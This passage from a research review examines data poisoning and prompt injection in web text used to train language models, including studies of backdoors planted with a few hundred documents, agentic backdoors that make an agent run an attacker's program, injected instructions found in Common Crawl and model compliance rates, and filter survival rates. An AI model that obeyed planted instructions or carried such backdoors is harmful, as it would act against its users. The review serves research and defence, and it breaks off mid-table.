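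The fixed-rule result supports the case for consistency, but the test conditions made the poisoning more likely to work. Half of the training text was corrupted, a share no group of site owners could reach on the open web, and the largest model had 86 million parameters. The rule was also unusually coherent. It turns "Paris is the capital of France" into "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", which is true, and produces a falsehood only where the text mentions something specific to France, such as the Eiffel Tower. Site owners corrupting their own pages would have to agree on the same substitutions to produce anything similar.

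## Instructions embedded in web pages

A prompt injection is an instruction planted for a model to obey, whereas a flipped fact or a swapped name is a statement that the model may come to repeat.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses. The system treats the employer's request as a trusted prompt and should treat the candidate's CV as untrusted data. But the model receives both as one stretch of text, so if the candidate has added a line telling it to call them the best applicant, it may do so. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the instruction in a document or web page instead of sending it to the model directly. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes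 the malicious instruction as acting on a model "as it completes the user's query", but a model in pretraining has no user query to complete.

### Obeying a sentence and predicting it

A chatbot that fetches a page adds the text to its context, the material it is working from, and then writes a reply that continues from it. An instruction in the context can change the whole reply. In pretraining the model writes no reply. Training only reduces the same kind of penalty as in the bridge example, added up over all the tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$ of a page:

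$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The training loss is a sum in which each term measures how well the model predicted one token from those before it. The words of an instruction enter this sum like any other words. Training on a page that contains an instruction for AI systems to delete their training data makes a model slightly better at predicting that sentence, but doesn't cause any data to be deleted.

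Bailey's hidden instruction after each blog post is an example. If a crawler collected one of those posts for training, the text after the instruction would be whatever came next on the page, perhaps a footer or another article, rather than a response that complied with it. If the model learned anything about what follows such an instruction, it would learn that the text carries on as before. It might memorise the instruction and recite it later, but that wouldn't mean it was obeying it. This conclusion is based on how training works, and no published experiment appears to have tested a lone instruction in pretraining text.

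### Showing compliance, or stating a rule

The outcome can change if the text also shows a model following the instruction. If thousands of pages show an assistant writing gibberish after the same odd phrase, a model that learns to predict those pages acquires a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 documents could be enough to plant a simple backdoor. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) used a small number of fine-tuning examples to teach a model to follow any injected instruction marked with a trigger word.

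*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an instruction without a demonstration can be harmful in training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. They wanted the agent to download and run an attacker's program whenever it met a trigger.

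They compared two kinds of poisoned document, each making up 0.1% of the training tokens. Demonstrations were transcripts in which an assistant encountered the trigger and issued the harmful command. Declarations stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change saying that a certain situation now calls for that command. The table shows the share of test requests on which the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries, after all post-training.

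| Trigger | Demonstrations | Declarations |
|---|---|---|
| A file path containing a certain company's name, in the user's own request | 3.2% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters, in text attached to the request | 0.0% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is on any single one. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

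so a rate of 92.7% could come from a single-try rate as low as 8%. That would still be alarming in an agent that many people use every day. The control tests were clean. Models trained without poison never issued the command, and poisoned ones almost never did so without the trigger.

Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn a habit of response from demonstrations and a belief about what a situation requires from declarations, and that later training on ordinary conversations can overwrite the habit but does not change the belief. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the work of Slocum and colleagues, whose models acted on false facts after training on text that only described them.

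A model in pretraining only learns to predict text, but that text can include descriptions of how software behaves, and the model may later act on them. A web page that says AI systems always refuse to summarise a certain site is closer to a declaration than to a one-off command. Still, publishing one such page is very different from what the researchers did in the experiment. At the main poison rate, they added roughly half a million documents, all teaching the same rule, directly to a dataset that someone else had already filtered. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. It worked on only 0.8% in a run with 20 times as much poison, so results this small are mostly noise.

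### Has a deployed model learned posted instructions?

There appears to be no solid case of instructions posted online affecting a model through its training. The main candidate is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that R1 dropped its safeguards when a prompt referred to Pliny's jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), and that it did so without using the internet. Pliny had posted jailbreaks for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the article concludes that DeepSeek had trained R1 on these.

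The article infers this from the model's behaviour alone, without evidence from the training data. Its co-author also wrote the jailbreaks. The prompt asked the model to free itself from its restrictions, which may have been enough to produce the behaviour, and the article describes no comparison with the same prompt naming an invented person. R1's training data may well have included text about Pliny, since many pages discuss these jailbreaks. But a model that has learned what a jailbroken chatbot sounds like can imitate one when a user asks, without having absorbed a command.

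Around the same time, Pliny claimed a similar success against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, the attack used the model's search tool to fetch text that Pliny had planted online months earlier. It was therefore ordinary prompt injection through retrieval, although the delay could suggest that the text had entered the model's training data.

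### Models that grade or rewrite training text

An instruction could also take effect before training begins. Some developers use language models to judge which pages are good enough to keep, or to rewrite pages in cleaner prose. These models read the page in their context, just as a chatbot does. An instruction to award top marks might get a bad page into the corpus. If a rewriting model followed an instruction to produce nonsense, the nonsense would replace the page in the corpus.

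Simple quality classifiers are immune to embedded instructions because they turn a page's words into a score and can't follow instructions. Models that can follow instructions are at risk, and the evidence about them comes from other kinds of grading. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers inserted a demand for the maximum score into school essays. The model's marks rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and by 16 points in the most extreme case. The grading prompt had no protection against injection, and the researchers think a few simple precautions would catch most attempts.

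Tests on scientific papers gave more varied results. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that planted instructions clearly affected most models. The few that resisted also tended to be bad at following the detailed formatting instructions for reviews, so they may have ignored the planted instructions because they were bad at following instructions in general. Newer models can be both competent and resistant. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that planted instructions substantially raised several models' scores for weak papers but had much less effect on GPT-5.4.

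People already embed instructions to AI systems in real documents and web pages. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes researchers who hid instructions to AI reviewers in their own preprints, as job applicants had done earlier with white text in their CVs. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam advertisement whose page contained many attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad checker.

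None of these experiments tested a model that was preparing training data, so the danger to curation pipelines is a plausible conjecture. Graf and colleagues found that a model's rewrites removed instruction-like poison, which is some evidence against the danger in rewriting. But that poison was meant to influence the model trained on it, not to instruct the model doing the rewriting.

### Google's scan of Common Crawl

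In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Google first looked for typical phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess what each suspicious passage was for and whether it belonged on the page, and people reviewed the results.

The second and third steps were necessary because most of the matches were harmless. Research papers, blog posts and security articles quote injections to explain them, and a phrase search matches these quotations as well as real attempts. A curation pipeline that deleted every page with such a phrase would lose much of the web's writing about AI security.

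Many of the real attempts were pranks, such as invisible text asking AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners asked for certain context to be included in any summary of the page. (Unit 42's own report opens with a similar note that AI agents should not follow the examples in it.) Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors, in one case with elaborate text that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written. Other owners wanted to keep AI away. Most asked it to leave, but one tried to lure it to a page that never finishes loading, much like a tarpit.

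Google's malicious category covered attempts to steal data and attempts to destroy it, for example by getting an agent to delete the files on a user's machine. Detections in this category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could reflect a modest number of new pages. It judged the attempts unsophisticated. Most looked like individual experiments or pranks, and Google saw few of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

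Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases misses unusual ones, so Google may have overlooked better attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a more elaborate campaign that the security company Zscaler found. The attackers built a fake software documentation page and raised its ranking in search results. They used hidden text to tell coding agents that fixing an error required a $3 licence key, and to guide them through paying the attackers in cryptocurrency. Like Zychlinski's cloaked page, this attack requires an agent that acts for a user, in this case one that can spend money.

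### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give counts, which Google's report lacks. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They grouped the 27,860 matches by similarity and sorted them by hand, keeping those that worked as instructions to a machine rather than as quotations or explanations. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 of nearly 25 million hosts (a host is roughly a website). These figures are minimums, because the search covered only known phrases, mostly in English, and would miss any text that a site showed only to particular AI agents.

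Site operators wrote about 81% of these instructions. Another 18% came from people who post material, such as job advertisements, on someone else's platform, and 2% came from users' comments. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an instruction in that copy.

To study what the instructions were for, the researchers added more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. That brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. The added instructions can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers had searched for them specifically. An instruction can serve several purposes, so some are counted in more than one row of the table.

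| Aim | Typical request | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Produce random numbers or endless repetition | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Data protection | Do not train on this text or reuse this profile | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing bots | Include a telltale phrase in a job application | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the current task and do something else | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation | Praise this product or cite this page | 1,521 | 139 |
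| Theft | Reveal secret keys or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

The data-protection row, which makes up 27% of the total, is the closest match to text meant to keep AI away. Adding the instructions that expose bots raises the defensive share to at most 47%, or less if some have both labels. About 10% are attempts to hijack a model for the author's benefit, by winning praise or stealing data.

Protection and disruption are hard to separate. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,795 had a protective instruction and 1,864 had a disruptive one, so at least

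$$1795 + 1864 - 2042 = 1617$$

had both. Often the two are the same text. One example demands random numbers and then declares that any company training on the site gives up its intellectual property. An owner who writes this wants to keep AI away and is willing to spoil its output to do so.

The instructions have varied aims, but many are copies. The researchers sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the instructions. One template, an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the study. The number of people who chose to add instructions may therefore be much smaller than the number of hosts, since one person or hosting package can configure many servers.

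### How often models comply

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They took 100 instructions, each from a different page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, which gave 5,200 summaries to check by hand.

| Format of the page | Summaries that followed the instruction | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
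| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the most dangerous format, probably because it removes the page code that shows an instruction is in a comment or in invisible type. The lowest rates are less reassuring than they look, since many of the longer inputs were too long for a model and produced no usable summary. Models with up to eight billion parameters followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4–3.4% for the other groups. In six cases, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

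A grading model in a curation pipeline would probably work under similar conditions. It receives plain text after extraction, and a developer with billions of pages to grade has good reason to use a small, cheap model. But about 70% of the instructions in the study were in places that browsers don't display, such as code comments and the headers a server sends with a page. Extraction should remove nearly all of these before the text reaches a model.

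## What survives crawling and cleaning

The second of the five premises is that crawled poisoned text reaches the training corpus. Two teams have tested this with archived pages and published filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments planted on other people's websites would get through, in an analysis they call HalfLife. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for the output of tarpits and Poison Fountain, then measured how much of it passes the filters.

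### Comments on other people's pages

HalfLife multiplies the three chances in the formula given earlier. The first is the chance that an attacker can place text on a page. To estimate it, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced comments in archived copies with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through Olmo 3's extraction tool and filters. The extraction tool kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

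The filters removed most of the rest. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. The English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, which leaves 5.5%. For a page picked at random from the crawl, the estimate is therefore

$$P(\text{include}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%, roughly one page in 750.

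Pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters weren't reacting to the poison. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from earlier attempts, but survival did not improve significantly, probably because the filters score a whole page and a short comment barely changes the score. One page passed with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the topic classifier labeled the page as education and jobs.

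Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents available for training Olmo 3, which is 0.067%. But 0.13% is a share of pages before cleaning and 0.067% is a share of documents after it, so comparing document counts is fairer. A monthly Common Crawl archive holds about two to three billion addresses, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), and 0.13% of that is 2.6 to 3.9 million. *Olmo 3* lists 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the cleaned pool, and 4.24 million in the final training mix. Planted comments from one archive would therefore affect somewhat fewer documents than Wikipedia supplies, though a campaign lasting several months might affect more.

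Comments would also add much less text. Three million comments of about 50 tokens each come to 150 million tokens, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks contributed 2.5 billion to the mix. To add even 150 million, the attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, which is some 70 to 100 million pages per archive.

A backdoor needs far less. To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about

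$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

pages at random, of which only about 6,500 would have comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

The 3.4% figure is probably too high, because it counts pages that display comments, whether or not they accept new ones. In another count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) had forms open to people without an account. An attacker who used only those forms would have an inclusion rate of about 0.03%. The researchers tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common platform for comments, with its default settings, but many real sites have spam filters or moderators.

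Anyone can buy advertising space on other people's pages, but the text of advertisements hardly ever reaches the crawler's output. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages. None contained a text advertisement, and 92.9% were empty because a script fills them only when someone opens the page in a browser. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% held a frame from another website, and browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% put text in the page, but it was all automatic topic links and stray code, not text written by an advertiser. The test excluded sponsored articles, which publishers add to their own pages.

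### What the archive has stored

Site owners can change the whole page, so they don't need an open comment form. To find out whether crawlers had stored text from sites that do this, Zhang and colleagues collected 173 candidate addresses, mostly from Reddit, and narrowed them to eight that people had publicly described as serving generated text. They then downloaded every copy Common Crawl had made of these pages between January and June 2026.

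The archive contained generated text from three of the eight, a total of 564 distinct documents. The Nepenthes maze supplied 495, a tarpit built by a blogger supplied 55, and Poison Fountain supplied 14. The archive had none from the other five. One blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another displayed its text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run. The researchers also found 4,353 documents on two sites run by Iocaine's developer, but counted them separately because no Reddit post had mentioned the sites.

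Six monthly archives together hold at least 12 billion pages, so the researchers found less than one generated page in every two million, even counting Iocaine's output.

All three sites belong to the people who made the tools. The only independent Poison Fountain site among the eight does not appear in Common Crawl, so there is no evidence yet that an ordinary website has passed Poison Fountain's text into the archive. That is weak evidence that none has, because the search would have missed owners who said nothing on Reddit, and Poison Fountain's text is too varied to find by its wording. Common Crawl also wouldn't contain poison that sites serve only to AI companies' own crawlers, and those companies don't publish what they collect.

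Archived pages also have to survive deduplication. The blogger's tarpit reuses a small pool of pages, so its 179 archived copies contained only 55 different documents, one of which appeared under 13 addresses. For Olmo 3, removing exact copies cut the number of filtered web pages by 67%. A poisoner who posts the same false page at hundreds of addresses may therefore contribute only one document.

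One generated page is known to have reached a released training dataset. FineWeb, a large public dataset, draws on Common Crawl archives up to June 2025. The Nepenthes maze was the only one of the three sites in the archive by then. Zhang and colleagues searched two of FineWeb's monthly sets, with more than 443 million documents in total, and found one page from the maze, the one about the Red Sox and the Dutch. Its timestamp matches Common Crawl's copy to the second. The two archives held 36 pages from the maze, and the team's reconstruction of FineWeb's filters keeps 3.0% of such pages, so one survivor is what it predicts:

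$$36 \times 0.03 \approx 1$$

This shows that text from a tarpit can end up in a training dataset. It doesn't show any effect on a model, since one page of babble among 443 million documents would change almost nothing.

### Survival in public pipelines

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the pipelines behind the text datasets FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. For most kinds of document, they ran about 2,000 examples through each pipeline. The table shows the share that survived.

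| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text does much worse than ordinary English pages in FineWeb and about as well in C4. Among the web pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. The text seems to do better than web pages in general because both pipelines keep only English, and just 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English. Many crawled pages also contain little text in any language. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) could extract at least 500 characters from only 58% of Common Crawl's captures.

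A single rule about the form of the words accounts for 97.2% of FineWeb's removals, so its low rate doesn't show that it detects falsehoods. Most Poison Fountain text looks like software documentation, and the same rule removes an even larger share of genuine documentation. Of the 158 text documents that the researchers had checked by hand, FineWeb kept 27, and 23 of those (85%) were defective, compared with 70% before filtering. The sample is too small to show that filtering raised the share of defective text, but it provides no evidence that filtering lowered it.

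Quality classifiers did no better. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which rates educational value, gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb's real web text (1.21 against 1.14). DCLM's classifier, used on its own, scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

Most tarpit text is filtered out, with 0 to 6.7% surviving. Iocaine's pages have almost no body text, so FineWeb's extraction tool extracted nothing from 1,999 of 2,000 pages. Nepenthes passes the basic rules because its babble has the word frequencies of real prose, but later filters remove nearly all of it. The blogger's tarpit was an exception. Its text is also babble, yet 69.1% of its archived pages survived FineWeb and 63.6% survived C4. When the researchers filled the same page layout with their own babble, FineWeb kept 91.9% of it, so layout alone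 can decide whether FineWeb accepts a meaningless page.

Filters for code remove much less. StarCoder2's pipeline for selecting training code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Nearly all the poisoned code was syntactically valid, and it referred to nonexistent parts of Python's standard library about as rarely as real code did. Filtering barely changed the share of poisoned code with defects, which was 66.5% before and 65.2% after. However, StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories rather than web pages, so the 93.6% doesn't apply to poisoned code that a website only serves to crawlers.

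Zhang and colleagues also tested text from three published attacks known to change models' behaviour. The poisoned text survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions of the same text. The filters' failure to recognise poison is therefore not specific to Poison Fountain.

### How far public pipelines resemble private ones

A page that passes one developer's pipeline can fail another's because the two use different tools to extract text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran DCLM's pipeline with three such tools. Of the pages that survived with at least one tool, 61% survived with only one. HalfLife's 0.13% comes from a single extractor and a single set of filters, so the figure could be quite different in another pipeline.

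The leading AI companies do not publish their filters, and recent pipelines can differ in basic design. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that starts with 245 billion pages, taken from outside suppliers and a selected part of Common Crawl. Its developers sort pages by subject and filter each subject differently, and they use no quality classifier for mathematics. Nobody outside the companies can measure whether private pipelines stop more poison than the public ones or less.

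### Judging a page by its source

Filters that look at form miss false statements, so developers could instead consider where a page came from. The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance called *AI Data Security* with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners in May 2025. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), it recommends checking the provenance of outside datasets, requiring digital signatures, and screening for "malicious and inaccurate material". A signature confirms who supplied a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the contents are true. An owner who poisons their own website is the genuine source of the false text.

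An approved list of documents is stricter. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested one in a system that retrieves building regulations, and the list worked better than any other defence in the study. But it gave no way to tell a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, and some poison still got through in descriptions that the system had extracted from excluded documents. Such a list is also much harder to keep for the web, where a developer wants billions of pages from sites that nobody has vetted.

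Hu and colleagues doubt that screening can stop a backdoor, because a small amount of poison may be enough and a filter would need to catch nearly all of it. Their most effective poison also read like ordinary technical prose. Missing some of the poison matters less with false facts, because pages with the correct facts can counteract it. If ten pages give the right year for a bridge and ten give the wrong one, removing half of the false pages cuts their share from a half to a third.

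Graf and colleagues suggest handling planted comments by separating what users write from the rest of the page, then removing it or filtering it more strictly. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. These measures would lose useful text, including comments that correct mistakes in the article, and they don't protect against a site owner who changes the article itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for sites that people publicly describe as traps, as all three captured sites had been. This is easy to do, but it misses traps that nobody has described publicly.

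Comparing snapshots of a page can reveal a recent change. CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* describes two attacks this might expose. In one, an attacker buys an expired web address that a dataset still lists and replaces its content. In the other, the attacker edits Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot for training. Graf and colleagues similarly propose flagging pages that have new comments since the last crawl. But legitimate pages change constantly too, and a page that was false from the start has no true version to compare it with.

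### Rewriting pages with a model

Developers who have a language model rewrite pages before training could remove poison by accident. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text, each in at least 250 pages that had passed every filter. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages where it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
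| Random characters as the answer to a question with a trigger phrase | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger phrase | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer to a question with a trigger phrase | Answer 70.0%, trigger 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than its rival | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore a good defence against gibberish and many backdoors. In the third row, most of the harmful answers survived, but rewriting usually removed the trigger that the backdoor depends on. About two-thirds of the fluent claims survived because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. The researchers did not test flipped facts, such as a wrong date, but a faithful paraphrase should keep those too.

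Improving the rewriting model may make this worse. *RePro* (2025) trains one with rewards for improving quality and staying close to the original meaning, but not for correcting errors. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found that a reward for faithfulness raised the share of faithful reformatted documents from 34.8% in the original model to 96.1%. A model that preserves true statements this reliably will probably preserve false ones too. One method, REWIRE, even rewrites and keeps low-quality documents that filters would otherwise discard, according to *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026).

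Rewriting models also introduce errors, so a developer's own cleaning step can add false information to the training data without any attacker. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) checked 501 rewritten texts from a medical training corpus and found invented details, tentative statements turned into confident ones, and a prescribing guideline with its meaning reversed.

Some poison survives even when every sentence looks harmless. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to ordinary requests. They deleted every answer with a detectable trace of this, then trained other models on the rest. Those models still tended to name the United Kingdom when asked for their favourites. None of the 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing every answer, consistently stopped the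 attack. But the researchers fine-tuned finished models, mostly on entirely poisoned data. The effect depended on the percentage of poison, and a site owner controls only a tiny share of a pretraining corpus.

### Looking for errors automatically

The most direct defence would be to check whether each page is true, but simple statistics can only catch babble. A filter can discard text with high perplexity, which means that a language model finds its words hard to predict. When Zhang and colleagues applied such a filter to text extracted from Nepenthes pages, only about 1% passed, though the pipelines they rebuilt don't include this step. The filter is no use against fluent falsehoods. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, lower than the 42 for real web text.

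Finding false statements requires a model that can interpret text, and the six models that Zhang and colleagues compared with human auditors did poorly. The best two matched the auditors on 80% of documents, while labeling every document "defective" would have matched them on 68%. The auditors found misuse of a real API in 40.4% of documents, but no model flagged it in more than 28.6%.

False alarms also matter when poison is rare. Suppose that one page in 10,000 contains a planted falsehood, and that a checker catches 90% of these pages but wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a million pages, it would flag 90 poisoned ones and about 50,000 clean ones, so the share of its warnings that are correct would be

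$$\frac{90}{90 + 50{,}000} \approx 0.2\%$$

A developer who already discards more than 90% of the crawl might accept losing another 5%, but would also have to pay for a capable model to read every remaining page.

*AutoData* (2026) describes a more cautious method, which prompts a Gemini model to list clearly wrong names, dates and numbers in training documents, using its general knowledge, and to leave out anything uncertain. This should protect well-known facts, such as the city where the Astros play. Obscure facts are the easiest to poison, and the method would probably miss a false one, such as a wrong opening date for a local bridge, because the model is unlikely to have learned the right date.

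## How much poison a model needs, and what later training removes

Poisoned text that reaches a corpus works only if it changes the model and the change survives post-training. Much of the alarm about text poisoning comes from an October 2025 study by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that about 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor, even when the amount of clean text grew enormously. A false fact is harder to plant because other pages contradict it.

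### The 250-document backdoor

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was normally trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a rare trigger phrase and then hundreds of random tokens. They trained three models for every combination of these settings, or 72 in total.

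They then had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the results. If $L$ is the total prediction penalty on a text of $T$ tokens, its perplexity is

$$e^{L/T}$$

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

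The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the poison rate was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

For the 600-million-parameter model the figure was 0.0035%, about 22 times higher, yet the attack worked on both. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts showing that the two largest models responded normally to the trigger until they had been trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then quickly began to produce gibberish.

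The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in other tests. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

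Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 poisoned documents are still enough at that scale. More complicated behaviour can also need more poison. The command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted barely worked with 2,500 documents.

Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any poisoned text into the training set, rather than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned page would be included could make that page longer.

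### Why a false fact is different

In the earlier calculation about the bridge, the probability of the false year was the number of false copies divided by the number of all copies. A rare trigger has no true copies to compete with. With $n_f$ poisoned documents and no clean document containing the trigger, the same formula gives

$$q = \frac{n_f}{n_f + 0} = 1$$

If a model sees enough poisoned examples to learn what follows the trigger, adding a billion clean pages doesn't change the result, because nothing in them teaches it a different continuation.

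Suppose instead that 250 pages give a false year for the bridge. The false year gets a probability of about 96% if ten pages give the true year, but about 0.25% if 100,000 do. A larger crawl will usually contain more pages with the true year for a well-known bridge, so a fixed number of false pages becomes less effective as the corpus grows.

An experiment without a trigger fits this explanation. The *Phantom Transfer* attack, which fine-tuned models to favour a chosen subject, worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. The poison rate was 40% both times. But the attack may already have been as strong as it could get with 2,000 poisoned examples, which would also explain the result.

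The experiments on known facts do not fully separate the effect of the number of false passages from the effect of their share either. In continued-pretraining tests by Churina and colleagues, false answers became much more common as the share of false passages rose from 10% to 90%. The total number of passages stayed the same, so the number of false ones also rose ninefold. A cleaner test would hold the number of false passages constant and add true ones.

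More copies of a false fact help up to a point. When Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a model on 40 false facts, the belief rate rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents per fact.

### Making a model worse in general

Some poisoners want to damage a model's overall quality rather than teach it anything specific. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by training pairs of models, one on clean text and one on partly corrupted text. They compared the models' perplexity on clean text:

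$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1$$

The damage roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. If $a$ is 1, cutting the poison rate to a tenth also cuts the damage to a tenth. If $a$ is 2, it cuts the damage to a hundredth. Halder and colleagues proved that $a$ should usually be 2 if a model's training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate, but their measured values were not whole numbers. They suggest that rare but informative examples are responsible, though they can show this exactly only in a simplified mathematical model.

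Both $C$ and $a$ increased with model size. In the formula, a larger $C$ means more damage at high poison rates, while a larger $a$ makes the damage shrink faster as the rate falls. The researchers deliberately used more poison than backdoor studies do.

This is discouraging for anyone running a tarpit. Fewer than one in two million of the Common Crawl pages in the previous section contained identified output from these tools. That share is far outside the range of the experiments, so a power law can't give the exact damage, but for any positive value of $a$, the damage shrinks with the share.

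### What outlasted post-training in 2024

Souly and colleagues measured their main backdoor before post-training. In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues followed several kinds of poison through both pre-training and post-training. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean example answers and trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

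| What the poison taught | Needs a trigger? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of replies were gibberish |
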